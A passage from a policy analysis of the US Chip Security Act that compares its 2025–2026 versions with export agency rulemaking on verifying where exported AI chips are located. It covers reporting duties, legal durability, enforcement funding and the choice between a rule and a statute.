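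Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) kept these changes. This August draft, meant for that year's defense bill, was plainly unfinished. Commerce's report on further mechanisms was due a year before the study it was supposed to describe, and a drafter asked in a bracketed note what record Commerce would keep.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a fuller version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) quotes that version's main passages in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

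| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce "shall require" a mechanism within | 180 days | One year | One year |
| The mechanism must | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Any technical or physical mechanism, with no examples | On-site audits, certifications by US-based companies, timing checks, or others Commerce approves | About four options, including on-site audits and timing checks |
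| Companies must report | Credible information that a chip has moved or that someone has tampered with it | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after time for repairs |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year; Commerce must then require those it finds appropriate | Within two years; Commerce must then require them | Within two years; Commerce may then require them |

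The March version was weaker than the original in most ways, but its reporting duty was much better. It would have required a report when a chip did not respond, which suits the timing method because a smuggled chip is likely to stop responding. Under the 2025 texts, a company that never looked for its chips would have had nothing to report.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he filed in June for the current defense bill, could undo that improvement. It says Commerce's rule "may include" the reporting duty, so Commerce could leave it out. Commerce would also have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations to Congress. It would have to recommend mechanisms that would effectively detect smuggling, but a reluctant secretary could recommend signed statements for most countries and then require little else.

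According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill on December 3, 2026. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from the June amendment, and neither chamber had voted on it.

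### What the bill would add to BIS's powers

The bill would make the most difference for sales that need no license. Its requirement applies to any covered chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers abroad, so a server bound for a German company in Germany would need a security mechanism. Under ECRA, BIS would first have to require licenses for exports to Germany or rely on the act's general wording about compliance measures, which a company could challenge. The bill would remove most of that legal risk.

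The June amendment would also let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. The 2025 versions covered only companies with a license or other authorization. The amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Rehman objects to making the record optional, because it would help with enforcement now and could help to verify an international treaty later.

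The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) makes a similar distinction between licensed and unlicensed companies. The office doesn't count new license terms as a mandate, because exporters already have no presumption that BIS will approve their applications. It counts the duty to supply information as a mandate on companies that need no license, though it expects them to have the information at hand. This analysis applies budget law and doesn't settle what ECRA allows, but it fits the view that the bill would change little for the server going to Malaysia and more for the one going to Germany.

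The bill would not close the gap for domestic sales, because the June amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Chips already abroad, such as those in a server that reached Malaysia in 2025, wouldn't need a security mechanism until someone sold or moved them, but Commerce would have express power to check their location.

The June amendment would make breaking the new requirements a violation of ECRA, with the same penalties. This addresses one criticism of earlier versions, that they set no penalties, but it would not raise the fines, which BIS's head of enforcement complained were too low.

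### Speed and public comment

BIS filed the November 2026 rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported the rule's release on the day it was filed. A finished rule can therefore bind exporters within three days, but preparing this one took longer, as officials had been working on it since at least August.

The statute would be much slower. If the June amendment became law on December 15, 2026, Commerce's recommendations would be due in mid-July 2027, a proposed rule in mid-September and the final requirement in mid-December, 31 months after Huizenga introduced the bill. Rehman points out that further mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, and she thinks dangerous AI could arrive before then. These are the latest dates allowed, and Commerce could act sooner. But a department that doesn't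 want to act could use a one-year deadline as a reason to wait.

Advance public comment, which BIS skipped for the November rule, would take up some of that year. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to consult chipmakers, security experts and academics, publish a proposal, and explain how the rule would work in countries that restrict the export of data.

For location checks, the consultation would be worth some delay. A data center operator knows how often its network fails and how many chips are out for repair in a normal week, and BIS has to know both before it can decide how long a chip may go without reporting its location. But BIS could get much of the same advice in two months if it published a proposal voluntarily.

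### Which technology the law would allow

An agency can change a technical standard as soon as it publishes a new rule. In October 2023, BIS revised the chip performance limits it had first set a year earlier. Nvidia had by then designed products that fell just under the old limits.

Under the bill, Commerce may accept any mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and may vary its requirements by region and company. For example, it could require a weekly timing check in Malaysia but accept a yearly statement from Microsoft. However, the main requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If engineers perfected a way in 2027 to identify each chip by its manufacturing variations, Commerce would have to wait for the later study to add it under the bill, although BIS could still require it under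 ECRA.

Congress would also be putting some weak methods into law. Rehman notes that inspections need only be "periodic", and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. She says she has no legal background, but this argument doesn't depend on one. Predictable visits make it easier to set out dummy servers, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Commerce could require surprise visits under the present wording, since inspections can recur at random times.

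The bill might narrow BIS's options for hardware. The June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate location features that need physical changes to a chip. This wording doesn't prohibit such a mandate, but if BIS later tried to require new hardware under ECRA, a chipmaker would quote it as evidence of what Congress wanted. BIS's legal position is already weakest on requiring chip redesigns.

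### How each can be undone

An administration can end an agency rule by issuing a new one or, in practice, just by making an announcement. The Trump administration ended the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule in practice with an announcement four months after BIS issued it. A location verification rule could end the same way, without a vote or a hearing. It could also become a concession in trade talks, as the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies apparently did in November 2025.

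The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by passing a resolution with a simple majority in each chamber, and opponents can't filibuster it in the Senate. The act probably covers BIS's rules even though ECRA exempts them from the usual procedures. The president can veto the resolution, so the act works mainly when a new president wants to cancel rules issued late in a predecessor's term.

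Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act would be the most damaging way to lose a location rule, because BIS could not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passed a new law allowing it. An administration that wanted location checks to last should therefore issue them well before its final months.

Repealing a statutory duty takes a new law, which normally requires 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The duty is therefore well protected once enacted, but the bill creating it can still be blocked before it passes. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to strip another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill, according to Faisal. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may now have to bargain.

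Commerce could also miss the deadline. When an agency fails to issue a rule that Congress ordered, someone harmed by the delay can usually ask a court to compel it. But ECRA exempts BIS from the law that normally allows such suits, and the June amendment extends the exemption to the Chip Security Act. A court might still intervene on some other ground, but it's hard to see who could show that the lack of a location rule had harmed them. Congress would have to rely on hearings, subpoenas and its control of the budget.

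The secretary may also waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that BIS's other powers haven't solved the problem of foreign competition. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation. Meeting these conditions would be much harder than posting a notice on BIS's website.

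Foreign buyers will judge the two routes partly by what happened to the Diffusion Rule. A data center that began preparing for the rule's security standards in January 2025 would have spent four months on a program that BIS then dropped. Its managers would be sensible to wait before spending money on the next BIS program, but they would have less reason to wait if a statute required it.

However, a rule can offer buyers a benefit in return. BIS exempted named Emirati companies from licensing in July 2026, and it could do the same for buyers that verify their chips' location. Under the bill, Commerce would only have to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should be exported to more countries. A Malaysian buyer might reasonably see the bill as a lasting duty with no promised benefit.

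### Money, staff and unused powers

A mandate accomplishes little if the agency can't carry it out. The best evidence on whether BIS can is *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a December 2024 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on how American chips kept reaching Russian weapons. The subcommittee's Democratic staff, then in the majority, blamed both Congress and BIS.

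Congress had given BIS too little money. Its budget was $191 million, and funding for its core work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, while license applications doubled from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries to make checks abroad. Its main computer systems dated from 2006 and were poorly suited to supporting a database of every exported AI chip.

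But the investigators found that BIS "has failed to fully use its existing authority". It didn't tell chip companies what their compliance programs had to contain or require outside reviews of those programs. It rarely charged companies with knowing violations and hadn't imposed large fines, even after admitting that it should.

The staff recommended that BIS make specific parts of a compliance program mandatory, and thought BIS could do so under its existing powers. A duty to check where chips are would fit into such a program, so the recommendation supports acting by rule. But the staff were writing about ordinary chips that reach Russia through distributors, and didn't consider whether BIS could make a foreign data center respond to a timing check. Their finding on fines is also out of date, because BIS's penalties rose sharply in 2025.

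The Chip Security Act would address BIS's reluctance but not its shortage of money, because Congress would have to provide funding separately. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the act, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031. A BIS rule of the same scope would create much the same work.

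Ten people would be less than 3 percent of the 370 extra enforcement positions that BIS has already requested, and may be too few. The budget office's list of tasks includes writing regulations, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not tracing chips that stop responding. If the requirement covered a million chips and owners couldn't account for one in a thousand each quarter, BIS would have 4,000 missing chips a year to investigate, on top of its existing backlog.

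The office also expects the bill to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties, which would bring in less than $500,000 over a decade. This is weak evidence that location checks won't catch many smugglers, though opponents could read it as a forecast of that. A bankrupt shell company pays no fine even when BIS catches it, and a smuggler deterred by the checks doesn't appear in the figures.

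Even without new money, a mandate would change what exporters do. They would have to arrange and pay for the checks and follow up on chips that failed, and an American server maker would do most of this simply to avoid breaking the law. The lack of money would matter at the next step, when someone had to visit, for example, a warehouse in Johor to find out why 400 chips had stopped responding. The House Foreign Affairs Committee addressed that problem separately in April 2026, when it approved H.R. 4505, which would station more export control officers abroad, according to a markup record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

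### Rule first, statute first, or neither

Some people would rather have no requirement at all. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants Congress to pass the defense bill without chip provisions, to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the technology is untested applies to a rule as much as to a statute. Opponents can also argue that the market is already solving the problem, because Nvidia recently decided to make foreign cloud companies run its monitoring software. BIS could then spend its money on agents and inspections, which can also reveal who is using a chip.

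The argument against a mandate is most convincing for Germany, where a mandate would annoy an ally and probably find few smuggled chips. It is much less convincing for Malaysia. Nvidia could drop its own requirement once Congress stops paying attention. More inspectors would help, but they would work faster if they knew which buildings had chips that had stopped reporting their location.

The case for acting by rule first is that location checks are still largely untested against cheating. BIS could start with licensed sales to Malaysia and the four other countries in the November rule, where its legal position is strong. If the time limit proved too tight or a landmark server proved easy to fool, BIS could correct the rule within weeks. Congress could then legislate after seeing a year of results. The plan is good if BIS is willing to do the work, but BIS still hasn't required location verification,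 which the White House recommended exploring in July 2025.

That delay is the best argument for a statute first. If BIS has had the power all along, explaining that power again won't make it act, and only an order from Congress will. Huizenga presents his bill as support for the White House's own plan, according to Ripon Advance. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a simpler reason after the March vote, saying that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it has to be confident that the Chinese military won't get them (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A statute would also survive the next change of president, which matters because the chips may run for five years or more.

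The third possibility is a statute that sets the duty and leaves the methods to BIS. The June amendment is close to this. It's probably the best of the three designs, because Congress is better at requiring checks than at setting technical details, such as how many milliseconds a reply may take. Under the amendment, however, BIS could meet the duty with paperwork, because a company's signed statement counts as a mechanism if Commerce considers the company reliable, and reports of missing chips are optional.

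Congress could fix this by setting a required result rather than choosing a technology. For example, it could require exporters to account every 30 days for 99 percent of the chips they ship to high-risk countries, and to report the rest. It should also restore the compulsory reporting from the March version and fund the officials who would read the reports. BIS wouldn't have to wait for these changes, because the June amendment leaves the agency's existing powers intact. It could require location checks on new licenses for Malaysia now and make them part of the statutory rule a year later.
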